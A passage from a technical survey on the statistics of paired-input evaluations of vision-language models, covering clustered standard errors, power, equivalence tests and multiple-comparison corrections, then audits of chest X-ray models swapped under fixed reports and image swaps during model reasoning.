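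*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on this kind of analysis. The first applies the full procedure to two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference to find. The second applies it to a case with a known effect. For a paired-input benchmark, the tester could run the first check by submitting variant A in place of variant B throughout, and the second by using an edit so strong that the answer has to change. The analysis is faulty if it often reports an effect in the first check or misses the effect in the second.

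### Pairs that aren't independent

The calculations so far treat the 500 pairs as independent, but pairs that share an image, a question template or a patient often aren't. If the repainted fence hides an animal's leg in one photograph, the model may get every question about that animal's legs wrong for the same reason, so fourteen such failures would be closer to one piece of evidence than to fourteen.

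Statisticians call a group of related items a *cluster*. If each cluster has *m* pairs, and the differences *d* of two pairs in the same cluster have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average difference is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

This factor is the *design effect*. It arises because the variance of the sum of a cluster's *m* differences has *m* variance terms and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, and each covariance is *ρ* times the variance.

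Suppose the 500 pairs come from about 36 templates with 14 pairs each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, so the 500 pairs give as much information as 139 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.6, from 1.5 to 2.9 points, which cancels the benefit of pairing. The 95% interval now runs from −1.7 to 9.7.

A correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the shared problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the standard error tripled. These correlations are between scores, and the correlation between paired differences may be lower, because pairing removes some of the difficulty that items in a cluster share. Testers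 should therefore estimate it from the differences.

Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. VisualFLIP has about 40 pairs for each of its 13 templates, so a *ρ* of 0.05 would give a design effect of almost 3.

When clusters differ in size, or the measure is a ratio like the collapse rate, a *cluster bootstrap* is convenient. It works as follows:

1. Put all pairs that share an image, template or patient into the same cluster.
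2. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Include every pair of each drawn cluster, and include it twice if the cluster comes up twice.
3. Calculate the result, such as the difference in accuracy, from all the pairs drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
5. Use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

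The right cluster depends on the benchmark. ModaLens resamples patients, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples questions with all their paraphrases. Repeated calls on one image also belong in the same cluster, because they aren't independent observations.

For an ordinary average, a formula gives the clustered standard error without a bootstrap. The tester subtracts the overall mean from every difference, sums the results within each cluster, squares these totals and adds them. The tester then takes the square root and divides it by the number of pairs. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

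Neither method works well with very few clusters. Thirteen templates give a poor estimate of how much templates vary, so the interval will tend to be too narrow. A tester who can't add templates can treat the 13 as fixed and resample pairs within each one, but the result then applies only to those templates.

### How many pairs a test needs

A test can be too small to detect the effect it is looking for. The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. For a true difference *δ* and a share *D* of discordant pairs, the number of independent pairs needed is approximately

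*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *δ*².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Detecting a 4-point difference with 12% discordant pairs requires 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.04², or about 590 pairs. With the 500 pairs in the example, the power is about 73%, so the test would miss a true 4-point drop about one time in four.

| Difference to detect | 12% discordant | 24% discordant | 36% discordant |
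| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 2,350 | 4,710 | 7,060 |
| 4 points | 590 | 1,180 | 1,770 |
| 8 points | 150 | 290 | 440 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. A pilot run on 100 or so pairs gives a rough value for *D*. Clustering multiplies the number of pairs needed by the design effect, so with 14 pairs per template and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 590 pairs become about 2,120. New templates help much more than extra pairs from old ones, because 590 templates with one pair each would be enough.

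Some discordant pairs come from random variation in the answers, which averaging several calls per image reduces. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one call to ten lowers the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited calls would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 198 questions.

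Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variance, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single call at the original temperature. The total variance is therefore no lower, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated calls.

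### Showing that an edit makes little difference

Suppose another tester runs only 100 answer-preserving pairs. The model answers only A correctly in seven pairs and only B correctly in five. The 2-point difference is far from significant, but that doesn't show the model is robust. The 95% interval runs from −4.8 to 8.8 points, so the data are also compatible with a drop of more than 8 points. A tester who wanted a model to look robust could always get a non-significant result by using fewer pairs.

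An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence for a claim of robustness. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The test must then rule out both a drop and a rise larger than the margin, each at the 5% level. In practice, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between minus and plus the margin.

The 100-pair test fails to show equivalence within a margin of 5 points in either direction, because its 90% interval runs from −3.7 to 7.7 points. Suppose a larger test has 2,000 pairs, with 125 right only on A and 115 right only on B. Its 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points, so the tester can claim equivalence. If the true difference is zero and 12% of pairs are discordant, about 410 independent pairs give an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 1,140 with a 3-point margin.

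In the 500-pair example, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the drop is statistically significant but could exceed the 5-point margin. With an 8-point margin, the same data would show a real but acceptably small drop. A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can therefore make almost any model pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets the bounds for its equivalence tests in advance. A sensible margin depends on how the model will be used. A 5-point drop may be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable in one that reads X-rays.

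Accuracy can stay equal while individual answers change, because flips in opposite directions cancel, as they do in McNemar's test. A claim that answers don't depend on the edit therefore needs an upper limit on the excess flip rate. In the example with repeated calls, the upper end of the 90% interval is about 6.8 points, so the model would pass with a limit of 10 points and fail with a limit of 5. Even a limit of 5 is lenient, because an edit that moved the probability of "yes" by 20 points on every item would produce an excess of only 4 points.

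### Many models and categories

An audit of ten models on four categories of edit involves 40 tests. If no edit affected any model, about two of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If the model in the 500-pair example is one of ten, its probability must be below 0.5%, so the exact probability of 1.3% is no longer significant. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.

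Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. In a broad survey, a tester may accept a few false alarms if they make up a small part of the findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits their expected share. Suppose the ten probabilities, in order, are 0.1%, 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.8% and six above 20%. The method compares them with 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.0% and so on, finds the last one below its limit, and counts that result and all smaller ones as findings. The fourth is below 2.0%, so four models count as affected, while Holm's method would count only one. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for a survey meant to select models for closer study, but a claim that a particular product is faulty needs stronger evidence.

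Some comparisons can be combined before any correction. If each item has six versions, a single Cochran's Q test checks whether accuracy is the same on all six. With two versions, it gives the same result as McNemar's test.

To show that an edit affects one category of questions more than another, the tester has to test the difference between the two drops in accuracy. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 6 points on counting questions and by 3 points on colour questions, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the first drop is significant, but this doesn't show that counting is more sensitive. The drops differ by 3 points, and if the two sets of questions are independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points. The same applies when comparing the sensitivity of two models.

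A statistical model can also analyse all the results together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend generalized linear mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This method estimates the probability of a right answer from several influences at once. In a paired audit, these influences could include the AI model, the edit and the difficulty of each item. The report illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks, where it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The gain depends on assumptions about how the influences combine, so a tester should check that the simple paired calculation gives a similar answer.

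### What to report

Two accuracies are not enough for a reader to check a paired result. The totals of 350 and 330 are compatible with anything from 20 discordant pairs to 320, and the standard error of the 4-point difference would be 0.9 points in one case and 3.6 in the other. The four counts in the first table of this section settle the matter in one line. The example needs the following entries, assuming that every pair has its own image and template:

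| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs and clusters | 500 pairs, 500 clusters |
| Right on both, only on A, only on B, on neither | 310, 40, 20, 130 |
| Difference in accuracy | 4.0 points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.0) |
| Flip rate and noise floor | 12% and 7%, two calls per image |
| Excess flip rate | 5.0 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.2) |
| Equivalence margin, set in advance | 5 points, not met |
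| Missing or unreadable answers | 0 |
| Number of tests in the audit | 1 |

Miller suggests a similar table for comparing models, with the difference, its standard error, the interval and the correlation between the scores.

NIST released a draft of a general guide to benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that its advice includes giving standard errors or confidence intervals and not extending claims beyond what a benchmark covers.

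Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes further passages from the draft. These distinguish random variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items, and warn that the analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. They also suggest publishing results for individual items alongside the averages. The Princeton researchers want the guide to require repeated runs. They ran each task five times in their own work and argue that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance. Repeated runs matter even more for paired inputs, because without them the noise floor is unknown.

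NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends running a power analysis when choosing a benchmark and checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that testers who adjust their prompts or scoring during testing record every change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

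Publishing the models' answers lets others apply a different test or choose different clusters. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* includes all 19 models' scores on every pair, so readers can recompute its tables without running a model. The calculations need no new methods. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results and describes all its routines as decades old.

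## A worked audit: X-rays swapped under a fixed report

A radiology report often contains the answer to a question a doctor might ask an AI model. If the report mentions fluid around the left lung, a model can correctly answer "Does this chest X-ray show pleural effusion?" without using the X-ray. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured how much less a model's answers depend on the X-ray when the model also has the report.

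### Four answers to every question

The audit uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from a hospital in Boston. It covers 3,199 cases from 293 patients, and each case has a frontal X-ray and the report from the same examination. For each case, the team picked a substitute X-ray from another examination, preferably one with different findings. All but 19 of the substitutes came from the same patient, with a median gap of 141 days between the two examinations.

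MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model from Google, answered 14 yes/no questions about each case, 13 on specific findings and one on whether there was any acute finding. It answered each question for both the original X-ray and the substitute, first with the original report and then with no report. This gave 44,786 pairs of answers with the report and the same number without it.

The audit compares flip rates with and without the report because a low flip rate with the report is hard to interpret by itself. The model may be relying on the report, but it may also be bad at reading X-rays, or the two X-rays may look alike. The last two explanations apply equally to both conditions, since removing the report leaves the question and both X-rays the same. Each case appears in both conditions, so a difference can't arise because one condition got easier cases.

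### The main result

MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 4.26% of trials with the report and 20.94% without it. The difference is 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15.6 to 17.7 from a bootstrap that resamples patients. Including the report eliminated about four fifths of the answer changes.

The report also reduced changes too small to flip the answer. The margin between "yes" and "no" moved by an average of 0.69 with the report and 2.31 without it. The margin moved by more than 0.5 on 78.0% of trials without the report, more than twice as often as with the report.

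A long text might distract a model from the image whatever it says. To test this, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues replaced the report with other texts in a smaller version of the audit with one question per case:

| Text given with the X-ray | Flip rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full report | 1.4 |
| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1 |
| Clinical boilerplate of the same length | 7.1 |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2 |
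| No report | 10.3 |
| Report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6 |

Neutral prose lowered the flip rate by only two points, while a single sentence containing the answer lowered it by seven, so most of the effect depends on whether the text contains the answer. Reversing what the report said about the finding, while keeping the same X-ray, reduced the share of answers that agreed with the original report from 93.1% to 4.3%, so the model nearly always followed the text.

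### Other models and a warning

The one-question version has a shortcut. Cases with a finding got a question about that finding, and cases without one got the general question. A model could therefore score 100% by answering "yes" to every specific question and "no" to the general one. To test other models, the team asked about six common findings in every case instead:

| | Flip rate with report (%) | Flip rate without report (%) | Difference (points) |
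| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0 | 19.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.4 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 25.2 | 20.9 |

The report had a similar effect on all three models, but that doesn't mean they can read X-rays. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B changed its answer most often without the report, yet its *balanced accuracy* on the original X-rays was only 53.8%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on X-rays with and without the finding, so chance is 50%.)

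All three models scored near chance on the substitutes, but those scores may be unreliable. The paper reports 9,531 label changes among the six questions but only 9,347 among all 14, which include those six. The two analyses must have used different labels or different substitutes. Flip rates don't depend on labels, so wrong labels would not affect the differences in the table.

Warning MedGemma-27B that the report might not describe the X-ray made almost no difference. In the one-question version, a sentence before the report gave this warning and told the model to answer from the image. The flip rate was 1.50% with the warning and 1.22% without it, compared with 18.26% with no report. On pairs where the swap changed the label, only 8.49% of answers matched the new X-ray's label. Offering "Uncertain" as a third answer didn't help either. The model chose it in 1.5% of cases with the report,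 about equally often for the right and the wrong X-ray.

### What the flip rate leaves open

If the model's answers followed the finding, they would change more often when the finding's label changes than when it stays the same. With the report and the original prompt, which didn't ask for "Yes" or "No", the answers changed on 4.30% of trials where the label changed and 4.81% where it stayed the same. Without the report, the rates were 14.85% and 17.65%. Removing the report therefore made the answers more sensitive to the swap in general, but not specifically to changes in the finding.

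The 9,347 trials with a changed label are answer-changing pairs, so the published counts also give pair accuracy, which was 3.2% with the report and 11.3% without it. When the model changed its answer on one of these pairs without the report, both answers were right in 1,058 cases and both were wrong in 330. Random changes would have split about evenly, so the model got some relevant information from the X-rays.

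The average also hides large differences between findings. For pneumonia, the flip rate rose from 2.5% with the report to 33.2% without it. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it fell from 6.8% to 4.6%, and for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, from 11.0% to 1.4%. With the original prompt and no report, the model's answer never flipped on these last two questions, because it answered "yes" on practically every trial. Several of the most common findings have this problem, so many label changes fall on questions where the model's answer hardly ever changes. This may partly explain why label changes didn't produce more flips.

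The labels are weak evidence of what the X-rays show. Software extracted them from the reports, and the audit counts a finding that a report doesn't mention as absent. Balanced accuracy was 77.0% with the report alone and 71.7% with the report and the X-ray. This drop doesn't show that the X-ray misled the model, because any answer that differs from the report counts as an error, even if the report is wrong. A radiologist's manual labels gave a similar result on a subset of cases, but they too were based on the reports.

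Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues used a separate program that classifies chest X-rays as a substitute for image labels. Without the report, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 37.4% of trials where the program detected a change in the finding and on 12.1% of those where it detected none. This suggests the flips are related to visible content. However, the program agreed only moderately with the reports, and it may respond to some of the same irrelevant differences as MedGemma-27B.

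Swapping a whole X-ray also changes the patient's position, any tubes and other illnesses. The direction of the beam can differ too, because some X-rays are taken from front to back and others from back to front. With the original prompt, the report lowered the flip rate by 10.6 points when both X-rays had the same direction and by 15.2 points when the directions differed. The swap therefore measures sensitivity to the whole image, not only to the finding in the question.

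### Which checks could have overturned the result

The appendices repeat the audit under other conditions. The main result would have failed if the difference between the two flip rates had disappeared in any of these:

| Version | With report (%) | Without report (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main result, written answers | 4.26 | 20.94 | 16.7 |
| Original prompt, first token | 4.70 | 17.07 | 12.4 |
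| The same with the text before the image | 4.91 | 12.75 | 7.8 |
| One question per case, first substitutes | 1.38 | 10.28 | 8.9 |
| One question per case, second substitutes | 1.34 | 10.00 | 8.7 |
| One question per case, third substitutes | 1.31 | 10.32 | 9.0 |

The readout was the most serious threat to the result. The first measurement compared the probabilities of lower-case "yes" and "no" as the first token, but MedGemma-27B almost always begins with a capital letter, so the two tokens together had less than 0.01% of the probability. The difference could have been an artifact of tokens the model almost never writes, but it was larger in the written answers.

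Putting the text before the image reduced the difference by more than a third, almost entirely by lowering the flip rate without the report. The direction of the result was the same in both orders, but the 16.7-point figure depends on the order as well as the model.

Drawing new substitutes hardly changed the overall rates, but it did change which cases flipped. Without the report, 554 cases flipped with at least one of the three substitutes, but only 139 flipped with all three. One swap per case can therefore estimate the overall rate, but it is a poor test of an individual case.

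Noise would have overturned the result only if, without the report, repeating identical inputs had flipped nearly as many answers as swapping the X-rays did. The team ran the model on its own hardware at temperature 0. In a 40-case pilot at that setting, answers never changed between repeats, and two full runs gave 45 and 44 flips. The pilot and both of these runs included the report, but a full rerun without it gave the same accuracy as before, 77.3%. At temperature 1, answers varied between five identical calls in 42.5% of the pilot cases, which would have hidden an effect of this size.

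The blank-image check was run only with the report, so it could not have overturned the difference, but it helps explain the low flip rate in that condition. Replacing the X-ray with a blank image changed five of 200 answers, while swapping it for another X-ray from the same patient changed six in a separate 200-case test. The similarity of the two X-rays therefore isn't the main reason so few answers changed. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark on rewording medical questions, also used blank images. MedGemma-27B had the highest text-only agreement of the models tested, at 84–89%, which suggests that it relies heavily on text there too.

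Some of the small pilots were misleading. In one pilot with the text before the image, 33 of 200 answers (16.5%) changed, but in the same test on all 3,199 cases, only 2.84% did. Chance can't explain such a large gap, so the pilot must have differed from the full test in some way other than size. The paper uses only the full result.

### Swaps and masks without a report

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, separates sensitivity to the finding from sensitivity to the image as a whole. Its questions don't include a full report. For each question about a finding, the team replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same label (an answer-preserving pair) and once with the opposite label (an answer-changing pair).

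In 452 cases, one for each region that a radiologist had marked as evidence of a finding, they also covered that region with a black rectangle. As a control, they covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed:

| | Same-label swap (%) | Opposite-label swap (%) | Marked region covered (%) | Control region covered (%) |
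| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first four systems changed their answers at least 22 points more often when the swap changed the label than when it didn't, so they used information related to the finding. They still repeated about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often after either kind of swap. Its figures for covered regions look dramatic but come from only 25 answers, because it rarely said "yes". LLaVA-Med-7B always said "yes".

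*ModaLens* published counts that allow a similar calculation. Among the answers MedGemma-27B initially got right without the report, 20.9% changed when the label changed and 17.6% changed when it didn't, a difference of only about 3 percentage points. The studies differ in their swaps as well as their models. Lotfinia and colleagues used other patients' X-rays and, with few exceptions, counted a finding as absent only if the report ruled it out. Both choices probably make the contrast between the two labels clearer. To test whether answers follow a finding, an auditor should therefore choose substitute X-rays by their label for that finding.

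Covering a region of the X-ray tests something narrower than swapping the whole image, and the result depends on where the control rectangle is placed. When Lotfinia and colleagues put the control rectangle in a far corner of the image, it changed 3.0% of Gemma-4-26B's answers, compared with 9.6% at the matched position. A corner contains little anatomy, so using it as the control makes the marked region look more important than it is.

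A low rate of change under the rectangle also doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence. When two radiologists answered the same kind of question with the marked region covered, they changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. They could often still recognise the finding from the rest of the X-ray. In addition, two radiologists who checked 120 of the marked regions judged only 58 and 47 of them accurate.

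Removing the X-ray altogether was less informative. When the multimodal models in the first three rows of the table got random noise or a photograph of a cat, they either declined or answered "no" to every question about a finding. Their accuracy on the questions they answered then depended only on how many gold answers were "no". The blind baseline, MedGemma-27B without images, scored 91.8% on the questions where every finding was present, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored 50–73%.

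### When following the report is reasonable

A report is an expert's reading of the X-ray, so a model may be right to follow it. Suppose the report is right about a finding 95% of the time and the model's own reading is right 67% of the time, close to MedGemma-27B's balanced accuracy without the report. If their errors are independent, the report is right and the model wrong in 31% of cases (0.95 × 0.33), while the model is right and the report wrong in 3% (0.05 × 0.67). When they disagree, the report is therefore right about nine times as often as the model. A model that never changed its answer when the X-ray was swapped would then be making good use of its inputs, provided the report normally belongs to the X-ray.

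That condition fails when a doctor uploads a new X-ray and an old report to find out what has changed. In the one-question version of *ModaLens*, MedGemma-27B gave the old report's answer in 89.9% of cases where the X-ray was more recent and its label had changed. Telling the model that the report described an earlier examination raised the overall flip rate by only half a percentage point. Such a model might keep reporting pneumonia after it had cleared.

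A model that follows the report is also of little use to a hospital that wants to find mistakes in reports, because it would tend to repeat them. Other models have also had trouble noticing conflicts between text and image. In a test described in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 did best, detecting 35.0% of mismatches between a medical image and the clinical text, while GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

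A model used to check reports could read the X-ray before it receives the report, so that the text can't influence its answer. But it must also read X-rays well enough. Without the report, MedGemma-27B answered "yes" to about 61% of the questions about findings that were absent according to the report-derived labels, so most of its disagreements with a correct report would be false alarms.

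## Swapping the image in the middle of a task

A tester can also replace the image after the model has started reasoning about it. The fixed input is then the question *q* plus *r1*, everything the model has written about the first image. The tester compares *f*(*q* + *r1*, *v2*) with *f*(*q*, *v2*), the model's answer about the second image when it starts afresh. A model that bases its answer on the second image should do about equally well in both cases, but one that builds on *r1* will give the answer for the first image. MedGemma-27B was in a similar position when it received an X-ray with a report about a different one, except that in this test the model wrote the misleading text itself.

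The test matters in ordinary use because models often write sentences like "let me check the figure again" while reasoning, and a user may take these as evidence that the model has checked the image.

### VisualSwap

Shi and colleagues made the 800 answer-changing pairs of VS-Bench for a test of this kind, which they call VisualSwap. In one pair, two geometry diagrams have the same layout, but an angle is 60° in the first and 50° in the second. The test has three steps:

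1. The model gets the first image and the question, and writes its reasoning and answer.
2. The tester replaces the image, keeps the text and adds a sentence in the model's voice that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again".
3. The model continues the same reply.

Before the third step, the software processes the whole input again, so the model has full access to the new image. The old image is no longer in the input, unlike in VisualFLIP's two-turn test, where both images stay in the conversation. The only sign of the swap is that the text doesn't match the image.

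The main measure is the drop in accuracy on the second image between a fresh conversation and the swap. These are eight of the 15 models tested:

| | Fresh conversation (%) | After the swap (%) | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 | 48.3 |
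| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-Instruct | 63.3 | 29.0 | 34.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 | 60.3 |

All 15 models did worse after the swap. Scores from ten repeated runs of the Qwen3-VL models had a standard deviation below 2 points, so noise can't explain the drops. The test included only open-weight models because commercial services don't let a tester write text into the model's own reply.

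The "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, had larger drops than the "Instruct" versions. Shi and colleagues describe them as nearly three times as vulnerable, which fits the larger Qwen3-VL models, but the ratio is below 2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and ERNIE-4.5-VL. The researchers also report that larger models often do worse. Among the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL in the table, the drop grows with size, but mainly because larger models do better in a fresh conversation. Accuracy after the swap is nearly the same across sizes, at 34–37%.

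Accuracy fell even when the models had only part of the earlier reasoning and no finished answer. With only a quarter of that reasoning kept, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 67.5%.

### When the user asks for the check

Shi and colleagues then ended the model's reply after its original reasoning and added a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The image was still the second one, and the earlier reasoning was still in the conversation.

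| | Model's own reminder (%) | User's request (%) | Fresh conversation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.6 | 58.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 36.6 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 61.3 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 34.1 | 85.4 | 88.8 |

The long text therefore doesn't prevent these models from reading the new image. An empty user message had little effect (37.9% for the largest Thinking model), so recovery requires both a new turn and a request to check.

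Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to *attention*, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it generates the next one. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, attention to the image rose by 1.07 after the model's own reminder and by 2.21 after the user's request. But it started lower before the user's request, so the final levels were closer, at 2.41 and 2.85. That difference seems too small to explain accuracies of 34.1% and 85.4% by itself. Attention plays some part, because doubling the weight on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%.

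### What the models reuse

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured repeated answers and new mistakes separately on the VS-Bench pairs, because accuracy alone can't tell them apart. They also edited the earlier reasoning to find out which parts influence the new answer.

A pair was used with a model only if that model had answered correctly about both images in fresh conversations. This left 4,159 of the 12,800 model-pair combinations across 16 models, ranging from 60 pairs for one version of Gemma-4-12B to 469 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The restriction makes it unlikely that a model failed after the swap because the question was too hard for it. However, like any selection on correct answers, it gives each model its own set of pairs and includes some that the model answered correctly by luck.

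Another model judged whether each reply matched the new gold answer, the old one or neither. These are averages over the 16 models:

| Earlier reasoning supplied | New answer (%) | Old answer (%) | Neither (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 14.3 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| Without some text that contains no evidence | 15.8 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
| Without the sentences that contain evidence | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

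(The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few replies matched both answers.)

When given the complete reasoning, the models mostly repeated the old answer. Deleting the evidence sentences changed this, while deleting other text hardly did. Deleting only the final answer had little effect on which of the two answers the models preferred. Fan and colleagues conclude that models reuse the observations and intermediate steps in their text instead of working them out again from the image.

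The split between evidence and other text is rough. The program counted a sentence as evidence if it contained a number, an option letter or any of a list of words that includes "angle", "so" and "answer". Most sentences in a worked mathematics problem contain at least one of these, so there may have been too little other text for a comparison of equal length. Deleting the evidence also deletes many early mentions of the answer. The experiment shows that the influence isn't confined to the last line, but it doesn't cleanly separate observations from answers.

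Fan and colleagues also tested whether announcing a check makes a difference. For four Qwen3-VL models, they replaced the sentence about checking the figure with "Let me continue the reasoning." The shares of new and old answers changed by at most 0.8 points. In this set-up, therefore, a sentence about checking the image did not indicate that the model would use the image more.

### How far the rates can be trusted

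The share of new answers averages 14% in the table above, but in a later analysis of the same 4,159 combinations, it was 59% after the model had received its earlier reasoning. Fan and colleagues warn that their analyses arrange the conversation differently, so rates are comparable only within one analysis.

In a control without the misleading text about the first image, models that had just reasoned about the second image got the same question again. They gave the correct answer only 55–57% of the time, although they had all answered it correctly before, but they gave the first image's answer less than 1% of the time. A high share of first-image answers is therefore better evidence of reuse than a low share of correct answers.

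Shi and colleagues found recovery when a user asks for a check, but a new message alone doesn't reliably lead to the right answer. When Fan and colleagues had the user repeat the question in a new message, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the old answer in only 7.0% of cases, compared with 56.2% when it continued its own reply. It gave the new answer in only 22.6% of cases, up from 15.8%, and most replies matched neither. The Instruct version gave the new answer slightly less often, in 44.9% of cases compared with 49.5%. The sets of pairs differ slightly, and repeating a question is not the same as asking for a check.

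To remove the influence of the old text, Fan and colleagues started a new turn and blocked attention from it to the earlier reasoning. Across five Qwen models, old answers fell from 39.2% to 3.7%, while new answers rose from 35.3% to 53.6%. The remaining 43% of replies matched neither, possibly in part because a 256-token limit cut replies off before they reached an answer.

Nobody normally swaps an image while a model is writing, so a model could reasonably assume that its own text describes the image it has. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested mistakes that models made on ordinary benchmarks, with no swap. They asked each model to check the image again, either with its wrong reasoning or without it:

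| Mistakes corrected (%) | With the wrong reasoning | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 |

Removing the wrong reasoning before a second attempt corrected 18 to 26 percentage points more of the mistakes than keeping it. Some of these corrections would have happened on any second attempt, but the difference suggests that keeping the wrong reasoning makes a second attempt less likely to succeed, even when the image hasn't changed.

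### Replacing the crops a model asks for

Some models can request an enlarged part of the image, called a *crop*, while they reason. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every requested crop with one of the same size from a random place in the same image. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the crops probably made little difference. The table gives results on V*, a set of 191 questions about fine details:

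| | No crops (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |

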